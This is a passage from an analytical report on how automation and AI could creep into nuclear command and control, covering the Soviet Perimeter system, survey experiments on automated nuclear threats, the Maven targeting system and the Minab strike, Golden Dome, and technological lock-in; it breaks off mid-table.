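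A similar fear in the Soviet Union led the KGB to develop VRYAN, a computer program that compared American and Soviet strength so that leaders would know when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted their leaders' view of the United States as aggressive, so the program's assessments made the leaders more afraid.

### Perimeter

The Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, is the best historical test of how far fear can push a government to automate. It was designed to send a launch order to surviving missiles after an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command, using rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, says these rockets could broadcast the order and the unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the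 missile fields. Russia's defence ministry says the system entered service in 1986.

Accounts differ in detail, but retaliation without the leader appears to work as follows:

1. The leader authorises a command post in advance to retaliate without further orders, probably when sending the preliminary command.
2. Sensors detect signs of nuclear explosions on national territory, such as light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure.
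3. Equipment confirms that the command post has lost contact with the leadership.
4. Duty officers in the protected post launch the command rockets.
5. Surviving missiles receive the broadcast and fire. Those in silos can do so without any action by their crews.

People therefore give the authorisation at the start and the launch order near the end. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers have to refuse.

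The original plan gave them a smaller role. Once switched on, the system would have launched the command rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. According to the 2001 chapter, the authorities rejected this plan partly because they might not have been able to stop the process. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that in the 1980s officials discussed switching on an automatic mode during a crisis and telling the enemy about it. The idea did not win enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way.

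The people involved gave conflicting accounts of whether the automatic trigger was adopted. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his staff had designed it. He said that his director and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Nine months before Surikov's interview, however, Korobushin had said that an automatic system was in place and did not need anyone "to push a button", although it would be switched on only in a crisis.

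A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had looked into automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable, as Burr and Savranskaya (2009) recount in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The records of Surikov's and Korobushin's interviews are summaries from notes, so they may leave out some of what either man said. The documents that Podvig cites make it more likely that the Soviets rejected automatic systems.

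Surikov recalled that the defence industry's side of the Soviet state approved the automatic trigger and a soldier stopped it. This is one man's memory of his own project, but if he was right, it is better evidence than most of the American record that suppliers push automation further than commanders want.

Rivalry clearly contributed to Perimeter. Nearly all the officials Hines and colleagues interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Korobushin also complained about American flying command posts, which he thought could activate a launch with a recording of the president's voice. He said the Soviet Union had developed "a similar but better system" in 1977. But the same leaders seem to have refused to let a machine make the final decision, even at one of the most frightening points of the Cold War.

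The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, which would make no sense if they had built it to frighten the United States. According to former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues, it was meant to reassure the Soviet leadership. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch on an unclear warning. Automating retaliation could therefore give people more time to decide whether an attack was real. But it also created a new danger. *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016), by Anthony Barrett of RAND, lists a false indication of attack from the dead hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

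The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"* quotes Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer in those forces, as saying that the system had been improved, but he did not say how. Ryabikhin mentions reports that Perimeter runs on AI software, but calls them unconfirmed.

### Proposals for an American dead hand

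In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They reasoned that new weapons shorten warning, and that if an attack could destroy the president and the communications system before the president gave an order, an enemy might think it could strike without retaliation. A machine that was sure to respond would give the enemy no reason to think so.

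One reply is that the United States needs such a machine less than almost any other country, because its submarines on patrol would survive an attack. The harder problem is ensuring that someone survives with the authority to order them to fire. The United States has relied on people for this. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in certain circumstances. The airborne command post is another safeguard.

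The comparison with the Soviet system also weakens the case for the proposal. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, so an American copy would not need AI to react within seconds. A system that launched on warning would be faster, but a false alarm could start a war with nobody able to stop it.

Even people who want more AI in nuclear operations tend to oppose letting a machine make the launch decision. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, wrote that a human should always take part in choosing targets and using the weapons. Lowther and McGiffin are right that a few well-placed warheads could kill the people who give the orders, but better-protected command posts and clear rules of succession would address that weakness without automating the decision.

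### Threats that a machine would carry out

Lowther and McGiffin wanted an automatic system to deter an attack, but a government could also use one to coerce other states. Suppose Russia invades a small NATO country and threatens to use nuclear weapons if the alliance intervenes. The threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation on Russia.

Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of deterrence theory, compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. An automatic launch system might work the same way, because the computer would launch regardless of the consequences and the leader would no longer have to choose a suicidal act at the last moment.

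Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on members of the British public and Parliament. They asked them to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if it detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft. Both versions said British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

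In the first public survey, each person read only one of the two explicit threats, and the automated version said a computer, not Putin, would decide. The second survey dropped that sentence and the matching one about Putin, which made the test harder. The members of Parliament (MPs) read both threats in random order, with the milder wording. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself.

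| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (0.6 points higher) |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (1.6 points higher) |

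The MPs' answers matter most, because MPs are closer to the decision, and they support only part of the theory. The theory was that automation would make people back down by making the threat more believable. The MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. The nine-point difference in willingness also represents only about ten of the 117 MPs.

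A leader could get much of the benefit without automating anything. Replacing the vague warning with an explicit threat under Putin's own control raised MPs' opposition to defying him by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automation added only another 0.18. In the first public survey, explicit threats raised the share who thought a Russian launch likely from 35 to 56 per cent. They also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, which would be bad for Russia in the long run.

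The scenario also told people that the system was real and switched on, which removed the biggest practical obstacle. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a government would struggle to prove this. It would not want to share its software in case an enemy found a weakness, and it would have a reason to bluff because a false claim might bring the benefit without the danger. In Horowitz and colleagues' version of chicken, the driver has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that the car can no longer turn.

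The experiments are reasonable evidence that an automated threat could affect the people who receive it, but they do not show that any leader would want to make one.

### A game in which both sides automate

Two states could both automate even though each would prefer that neither did. A simple game with invented payoffs shows how. Each state chooses whether to keep people in charge of launch or to automate it. If only one automates, it gains 3 points because its retaliation becomes more certain or its threats more believable, and the other state loses 3 points. Both states also lose 1 point for each automated system, because an accident could draw them into a nuclear war.

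| | B keeps people in charge | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 2 |
| **A automates** | A: 2, B: −4 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B keeps people in charge, A does better by automating (2 instead of 0). If B automates, A still does better by automating (−2 instead of −4). B faces the same choice, so both automate and end up with −2, although both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Here the gain from automating is the same whatever the other state does:

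*gain from automating = value of the advantage − cost of the added accident risk = 3 − 1 = 2*

The result no longer holds if this gain becomes negative. If both states have secure second-strike capabilities, the advantage might be worth only half a point, and the gain falls to −0.5. If leaders count the accident risk as a loss of 4 points, the gain falls to −1. Schwartz and Horowitz propose that governments threaten economic sanctions against any state that builds an automatic launch system. Sanctions that took away more than 2 points would also make the gain negative, provided that other states could detect the system.

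Suppose instead that automated threats do not work, so automating first brings no advantage, but a state still loses 3 points if only its rival automates. A state that automates alone now gets −1, so each state should do what it expects its rival to do. The outcome is less certain in this case, because it is stable for both states to keep people in charge and also stable for both to automate.

Each state's choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to automate. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will automate, A's expected payoff is −1 − *p* from automating and −4*p* from keeping people in charge. Automating looks better once *p* is above one-third, so a state could automate even if it thought its rival probably would not. A bluff that raised a rival's estimate from 20 to 40 per cent could lead the rival to build a real system.

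This second version seems closer to the present. The British experiments found only a modest benefit from automated threats, while participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop said the United States and China each assumed the other was pursuing AI in NC3. Satellite images can be used to count silos but not to identify the software a command post is running, so neither side can easily correct a wrong guess.

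### Leaders who guard their authority

The game leaves out the leader's interest in staying in control. A president or dictator who automates launch gives up the most important decision in the state, and Schwartz and Horowitz concede that leaders are often reluctant to hand over such decisions. If a leader values that control at more than 2 points, the first game no longer leads to automation. China and the United States both said in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their leaders gave up little by saying so if they already wanted to keep that control.

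Autocrats have reason to fear their own officers, and Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime worried about a coup could automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people controlled them. Such a regime could let machines carry out the leader's launch order, which would take power from officers who might disobey, and still be reluctant to let a machine decide whether to launch, which would take power from the leader. Soviet leaders seem to have seen it this way, since they accepted silo missiles that could fire without their crews but refused an automatic trigger.

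A leader's desire to guard their own authority is much weaker protection against automation creep, because software that filters missile tracks or suggests a confidence level leaves that authority formally intact. The leader may never hear of it.

A secure second-strike capability is also only a partial remedy. It greatly reduces the fear of losing the ability to retaliate, and Schwartz and Horowitz call it the surest way to avoid being trapped by an automated threat. But British MPs were still somewhat more willing to back down when the threat was automated, even though Britain has nuclear-armed submarines. A secure second strike also wouldn't remove the ordinary reasons for wanting better warning software.

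### Is there an arms race?

Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. In an arms race, rivals drive each other to build up forces much faster than they normally would, and he did not think military spending on AI fitted that description. He saw countries competing to adopt a technology with many uses, most of them outside weapons. He still worried that belief in a race would lead governments to skimp on testing.

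Scharre's argument needs some updating for military AI as a whole, because Hegseth's order to clear away "blockers" such as testing is close to what Scharre feared. For NC3, his description still fits the public evidence well, since the known AI contracts are small and, by his later account, nuclear uses of AI have a low priority at the Pentagon. No public record shows the United States automating a particular nuclear task because Russia or China had automated it first.

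Perimeter came closer to an arms race, since Korobushin described it as a response to an American system. But it was a deliberate project that senior leaders debated and limited, so it does not count as automation creep. In the United States, rivalry probably matters more in how officials judge small proposals. An official who believes China is ahead will find it harder to ask for another year of testing, and has no reliable way to check that belief.

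## How automation enters through conventional military systems

A government could keep AI out of its nuclear systems and still have AI shape what its leader hears during an alarm, because nuclear and conventional missions can share sensors, networks or software. This sharing, called entanglement, contributes to automation creep when software approved for conventional work reaches nuclear staff through shared equipment and data. Strategists have mostly worried about a different risk of entanglement, that an attack on shared equipment during a conventional war would look like the start of a nuclear one.

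Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of STRATCOM, told senators in 2022 that the American military could not keep conventional and nuclear command and control apart. "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that," he said, according to C4ISRNET's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022).

### From a satellite image to a nuclear briefing

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a commercial satellite photographs a Russian missile base during a tense week.

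1. Image-recognition software labels some long vehicles outside their garages as mobile missile launchers, with 80 per cent confidence.
2. A targeting system built for conventional war puts the launchers on a shared map, which leaves out the percentage.
3. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the day's activity. The summary states that a missile regiment has left its base.
4. A second agency receives the same label through another feed and reports that the regiment is dispersing.
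5. The next night, infrared satellites raise an ambiguous alarm. An officer tells the president that two agencies had reported the regiment on the move.

The warning satellites, the conference call and the launch codes all work as they did before, without AI, but the president has twice heard the same guess presented as a fact.

Suppose the alarm alone puts the odds of a real attack at 1 to 100, and a report of dispersal is five times as likely before an attack as at other times. The president should count the report once, but seems to have two:

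*counted once: 1/100 × 5 = 5/100, or a chance of about 5 per cent*

*counted twice: 1/100 × 5 × 5 = 25/100, or a chance of 20 per cent*

Intelligence staff made this mistake long before they had AI. Software makes the mistake harder to catch because it produces far more reports, and a fluent summary may omit the sources of its claims.

### Shanahan's indirect pathways

Shanahan describes four ways in which AI could affect a nuclear decision without having any formal part in it.

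The first is cascading error, in which one model's mistake becomes another model's input. An enemy could start a cascade deliberately, for instance with a faked recording of a leader. He also worries that connected models could behave in ways nobody programmed into any of them.

His next concern is hidden influence from AI in adjacent systems, such as conventional sensors and intelligence networks. Nuclear staff might be careful with AI, but they cannot allow for its influence if they don't know it is being used. Language models used in analysis are a third pathway, and Shanahan thought in 2025 that they were still too brittle and opaque to be trusted with intelligence for nuclear decisions.

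The last is software agents, which can carry out a series of tasks on their own. In the invented example, an agent could have found the image, updated the map and sent out the summary before any analyst looked at it. Shanahan thinks it will be much easier to give agents tasks than to enforce limits on what they may do.

He reasons from how the systems connect and gives no case in which AI in a conventional system misled a nuclear staff. Three American programmes provide some evidence of how likely that is.

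### Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to link the sensors and weapons of all the U.S. armed services and allies. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act". Machines would extract and process data directly from sensors, and AI would help speed up commanders' decisions. According to the strategy, AI will also create a need for "pre-approved, event-driven" authorities, which are permissions that take effect when a specified event occurs.

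Integration with NC3 is one of the strategy's five lines of effort, but the public summary covers it in one sentence, which says it will happen "where appropriate". Janes reported that the classified version would contain the details.

There are good reasons to connect nuclear and conventional command systems. A study presented through NDIA, the US defence industry's association, assumed that the United States lacked the means to command nuclear and non-nuclear operations together, including after nuclear weapons had been used. With more connections, an order to launch or to stop would also have more routes to its destination. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Hays and his co-author Sarah Mineiro as saying that modern command systems are so integrated that NC3 has to become part of the wider network. Hays wants NC3 modernisation to fit with CJADC2, but insists that this must not compromise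 the safety and control of nuclear weapons.

In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Golden Clouds* (2025), VanHerck, the former NORAD commander, explained how the connections might work. He wants sensors to send their data to a common layer instead of having engineers connect every system to every other one. Software would combine the data there, and users would take what they needed. For example, he said, the system that controls America's ground-based missile interceptors would stay in place but share its data and receive more from other sensors.

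VanHerck was talking about missile defence, but the same design would make automation creep in NC3 hard to detect. An inspector could find that a warning computer had not changed in ten years, even though much of its data now came through software that no nuclear official had examined.

Progress on CJADC2 may be slower than the strategy suggests. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that Congress's auditor recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its CJADC2 investments and measure progress. Without one, the Pentagon would also struggle to tell how far conventional software had spread into nuclear work.

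### Maven and the Minab school strike

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data and uses AI to help commanders choose targets and coordinate operations. American forces used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two of their Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

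The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described a series of small failures. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Walls had separated it from the base by 2017. In 2019 an analyst noted changes to the site in a system that was not connected to the database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

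Maven helped cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. The Pentagon had also cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

The causes remain in dispute. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. UN investigators concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Trump administration first blamed Iran, but that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a finding that targeting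 staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This seems to conflict with a commercial image from 2018 that shows a football pitch and play markings. The Pentagon had not released its report by late September, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

On this evidence, haste and misplaced trust contributed more than any malfunction. The old database entry would also have misled people working by hand, but they would have had more time to notice the mistake.

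Agahi treats Minab as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The comparison applies only loosely to missile warning, which starts with live sensor data. Nuclear planning is a closer match because planners also choose targets from intelligence records, and so is the stage of an alert when officers ask whether the alarm fits the wider situation.

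After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag problems that people had missed, and it has reportedly caught some already. NORAD responded to the false alarm of June 1980 partly by requiring its commander to release every warning message. The known change to Maven instead added an automated check, which some staff had wrongly assumed the system was already doing. This may well prevent a similar strike, but it also moves more of the assessment to software.

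Minab also complicates the case for keeping systems separate, because the school might have been spared if the analyst's note had been in a system connected to the database.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the United States. The programme's own cost estimate is $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office has estimated more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, the first stage is due in 2028 and is meant to stop an attack by a "rogue nation" or a small strike aimed at US leaders. The full system is due in 2035.

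General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, wants operators to be able to set the amount of automation "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). In September 2026 he said that people could approve everything in peacetime and that automation would increase as a threat accelerated.

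Others have firmer views on how much to automate. VanHerck would let software rank the options but leave the decision to fire to a person. An advocate from the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton told Defense One (2025) that people should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", supervising the machine instead of approving each step. He thought this could cut a crew from a dozen people to two. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, says Golden Dome must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

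The pressure to automate is strongest for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes, so these interceptors would have to fire before the president's briefing, which starts at minute 9 on Blair's timeline of an attack.

An officer facing a large missile attack could decide once whether to defend, then leave software to match interceptors to missiles. Only the matching has to happen at machine speed. If 300 missiles rose at once and the defenders had two minutes to shoot, one person would have 0.4 seconds to approve each shot.

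In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support Golden Dome but think Guetlein's adjustable setting leaves the main questions open. They ask who decides that a threat has accelerated, how the system handles an object that could be a missile or debris, and what happens if an enemy learns how to change the setting. Among the contracts awarded so far, they found none for the rules that would connect sensors to interceptors. They want those rules written and rehearsed in advance, as in Israel, where a radar detection can set off a public warning without a person's approval. A mistaken interception is more serious than a false siren because it might destroy another country's space rocket.

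An error by a missile shield would be far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch, so heavy automation is easier to justify in a shield than in NC3. A shield that protected American forces could also reduce the pressure to launch hastily. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* notes that Trump's order includes guaranteeing the country's second-strike capability.

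The danger for nuclear decisions is that the shield's software could influence the people who assess attack warnings. Some of the new warning satellites will serve both missile defense and nuclear warning. If the shield had already classified 40 objects as missiles and fired at them, a warning officer would find it hard to report low confidence that an attack was under way.

### Left of launch

"Left of launch" operations try to stop a missile before it takes off, using methods such as cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The name refers to a timeline on which events before the launch appear to its left.

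The New Republic traces the first public use of the term "left of launch" to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy. In 2019 a Trump administration review included attacks on missile launchers, along with interceptors, in missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability. Guetlein has since said that Golden Dome will include "left of launch counterattacks". "Counterattacks" may mean only strikes on launchers after an enemy has fired its first missiles, but the same weapons could be used before it fires any.

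Russia and China have jointly condemned this part of the project, saying it denies the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Left-of-launch weapons are strategic non-nuclear weapons of the kind Futter and Zala describe, and using them would leave fewer missiles for American interceptors to stop. Cyber operations add another difficulty because the attacker usually has to get into a network well before a crisis. A Russian officer who found American software inside a missile command network could not tell whether it was there for an emergency or for a surprise attack.

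Left-of-launch operations also depend more on AI-assisted intelligence than missile warning does. Before a launch, satellites have no rocket plume to detect and radars have no missile to track, so analysts cannot apply the two-sensor rule. They have to infer an enemy's intentions from vehicle movements, fuelling and messages. Rhombus, the AI forecasting company, reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client. Military Embedded Systems' *Golden Dome* (2025) proposes having algorithms combine cyber and other methods of stopping missiles before launch, but this is a supplier's idea and not evidence that the Pentagon is building such a system.

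Better intelligence could also prevent an attack. Rhombus officials told Politico that their software had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. This is the company's account of its own product, but the benefit is plausible.

### What separation protects

Defenders of the present arrangements can reply that nuclear and conventional systems remain separate where it matters most, in launch orders and missile warning. Launch orders need valid codes and travel over protected links, so a mistake in Maven cannot fire a nuclear missile. Missile warning has its own channel, centred on Cheyenne Mountain, which collates data from ground and space sensors (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Radar must confirm an infrared alarm, and a language model's summary cannot create a radar track.

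Nuclear equipment must also meet separate safety and control standards. Congress's defence act for 2025 contains a policy statement, quoted by Hays, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks on whether an order is genuine and the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry it out.

This reply is convincing about the risk of an unauthorised launch and fairly convincing about false detection of missiles. It is much less convincing about the risk to people's judgement of what is happening, because safety certification covers equipment, not every sentence in an intelligence briefing. The dedicated warning channel would also help least in a regional nuclear war, which Chambers and colleagues consider more likely than an all-out attack, because the president would then rely heavily on conventional intelligence.

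The Nuclear Threat Initiative's science advisers raised a similar concern, that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if technology makes the person's information unreliable (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*).

### What leakage would look like

Public sources document sensors shared by conventional and nuclear systems, and plans to share more data between them, but no case in which an AI error in a conventional system reached a nuclear briefing. Such a case may have been kept secret, or nobody may have looked for one.

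The most direct evidence would come from an exercise in which auditors traced each statement made to the person playing the president back to its source. Finding unlabelled AI output, or two seemingly separate reports based on the same image, would be clear evidence of leakage. Technical agreements that listed CJADC2's data layer as a source for missile warning would show that errors could pass from one to the other, but not that any had.

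Exercise planners could also put a harmless false report into a conventional system and see where it turned up. Charles Flynn, a retired general who spoke alongside VanHerck, proposed something similar for conventional networks, comparing it to injecting dye into blood. A nuclear command could run the same exercise twice, once with its conventional intelligence feeds and once without them. If its officers reported about the same confidence both times, the defenders of separation would have good evidence.

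## Why automation is hard to reverse once it is built in

If a nuclear command ran an exercise without its conventional intelligence feeds, it might find that its officers could no longer do the job. The feeds would then be hard to remove, even if the command no longer trusted them. Critics of automation creep expect this to happen often, which would make small approvals much harder to undo than to grant.

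### What lock-in means

Lock-in is a state in which leaving a system is worse than staying, even if a different choice would have been better at the start. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that it can arise even when everyone chooses sensibly. In his example, two technologies improve as more people adopt them. The first person to adopt technology A gains 10 points, while the first to adopt B would gain only 4, so everyone picks A. After 50 adoptions, A is worth 15 points to the next person. B would have been worth 19 if the same 50 people had chosen it, but nobody did, so it is still worth 4 and the next person picks A.

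Paul David, another economist, had argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard survived for a similar reason. Typists learned the layout their employers used, and employers bought machines that typists could use. He and Arthur helped to popularise the term "path dependence" for outcomes that depend on early and sometimes accidental events. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any other keyboard was better, and that the inventor of the main rival seemed to have been involved in some of the tests that favoured it. Their objection also applies to nuclear warning. A command may keep its software simply because it works, so the software is locked in only if officials would choose differently when starting again.

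The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power networks, used the term "technological momentum" for a related process. People can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, it acquires trained staff, suppliers and budgets, and people increasingly have to adapt to it. Hughes thought a strong enough outside force could still change its course.

David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing the technology has become slow and expensive.

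### How the cost of removal grows

Suppose a warning centre installs a missile-track filter that would cost $4 million to remove. Other offices then connect their own systems to the filter's output. Each connection adds $3 million to the cost of removal, because engineers would have to rewrite and retest the connected system. The centre later discovers a flaw in the filter, and officials judge that removing it would be worth $20 million.

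*cost of removal = $4 million + $3 million × number of dependent systems*

| Dependent systems | Cost of removal | Net gain from removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 million | $16 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 4 | $16 million | $4 million |
| 6 | $22 million | −$2 million |
| 8 | $28 million | −$8 million |

After the sixth connection, removing the system is no longer worthwhile, but the office that adds that connection considers only the cost of its own work. If offices connect two systems a year, the centre has less than three years to find the flaw, which may not be enough. American warning crews see roughly five real missile events a month, or about 150 in two and a half years. A flaw that affected one real event in 500 would have only about a 26 per cent chance of appearing in that time.

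Better design could change the result. If every system used a standard connection that cost $1 million to rework, removing the filter with six dependents would cost $10 million and still be worthwhile. The $20 million benefit is also a judgement, and officials who thought the flaw might contribute to a nuclear war would put it far higher. They would remove the filter however many connections it could realistically have. But people who have used a filter every day for three years without seeing it fail may find that risk hard to believe.

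### What keeps a system in place

Users quickly come to depend on a new system when it replaces several old ones. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used for data analysis. A commander who wanted to leave Maven would have to revive those systems or find substitutes for them. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) describes a March 2026 decision to make Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier for the rest of the military to adopt.

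Manual work also becomes harder to resume once the people who did it have gone. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells the software, so the figures may be generous. If they are even roughly right, a command that had reassigned the other 49 planners could not return to its old methods without planning far fewer strikes.

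Staff can lose skills even if they stay in their jobs. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that people who relied too heavily on AI might panic if it failed. People can relearn lost skills, though. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, because of fears that an enemy could disrupt GPS. Nuclear warning officers would find relearning harder because they have no real attacks to practise on.

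War plans can come to require a machine's speed. When the US Air Force began to deploy intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s, it wanted a force that could launch within minutes, an idea that the National Security Archive (2019) says the Minuteman missile embodied. By the 1970s, planners feared that Soviet missiles could destroy the silos. They proposed to hide 200 new MX missiles by moving them among 5,000 shelters, but Nevada and Utah rejected the plan. The Pentagon instead put 50 of the missiles in Minuteman silos and adopted a posture of launching under attack, supposedly as an interim measure. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, the main attraction of this posture was its low cost, and it is still in effect 50 years later.

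The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) argues that the policy of keeping these missiles ready for fast launch has outlived the technical limits that shaped it. The report blames influential groups that benefit from the weapons and policymakers who assume that the present arrangements must be the result of careful thought. However, Chambers and colleagues believe that a fast launch option still deters an attack, so the policy's survival is only suggestive evidence of lock-in.

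A military can still depend on a supplier's equipment after the supplier has closed. Much of the equipment for America's land-based missiles came from companies that no longer exist, such as Hughes Aircraft, which closed in 1997. Time reports that maintenance crews take spare parts from warehouses, pay contractors to make new ones and have occasionally scavenged them from military museums. A machine-learning model is much harder to copy than a circuit board, which a contractor can reproduce from its specifications. Another company would need the trained model itself, because retraining on even the original data might not reproduce its behaviour exactly.

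A faulty system can stay in service while its replacement waits for certification. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. Nuclear systems have their own safety standards, which could make the process longer. But certification also delays the first installation of a system, so strict requirements limit automation creep as well as making it harder to undo.

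Finally, rivals may adapt. Suppose software gives a president five more minutes to decide, and an enemy responds by deploying missiles that arrive five minutes sooner. The president now has only as much time as before the software was introduced, and removing it would leave five minutes less. The evidence for this mechanism is the weakest of the six. Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. This might persuade the United States to buy more AI to protect its data, but it might also make AI less useful and easier to give up.

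### The Minuteman launch controls

The Air Force had to change Minuteman's launch controls while it was still building them. Under the original design, a launch order fired the missiles in groups of 50. Commanders could hold back whole groups of the planned 600 missiles, but could not choose individual missiles. John Rubel, a senior Pentagon research official, was among those who objected, and later described the dispute in his memoir, *Doomsday Delayed*.

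The Kennedy administration wanted to be able to strike selected targets and keep other missiles in reserve. In July 1961 the Air Force asked a committee under James Fletcher, a physicist who later ran NASA, to find ways of making Minuteman more flexible and to review its safety. The US Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) was finished that September. (National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal* says that each crew had to fire its ten missiles together, but the committee, which examined the design at the time, gives the figure of 50.)

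One flaw the committee found was that if one crew sent a launch order and another blocked it, the missiles stayed primed. A single further order from a different control centre would then fire them, and someone had to act at every silo to return the system to normal.

Testing and approving a major change could take two years. The first wing of missiles was due in July 1963, so a change of that kind proposed when the committee reported might have come two months too late for it. Further wings were to follow every three months. The committee compared several alternatives to the existing design, and the table shows how much they differed in difficulty.

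| Proposed system | What it offered | Earliest use in new silos | Adding it to finished silos |
|---|---|---|---|
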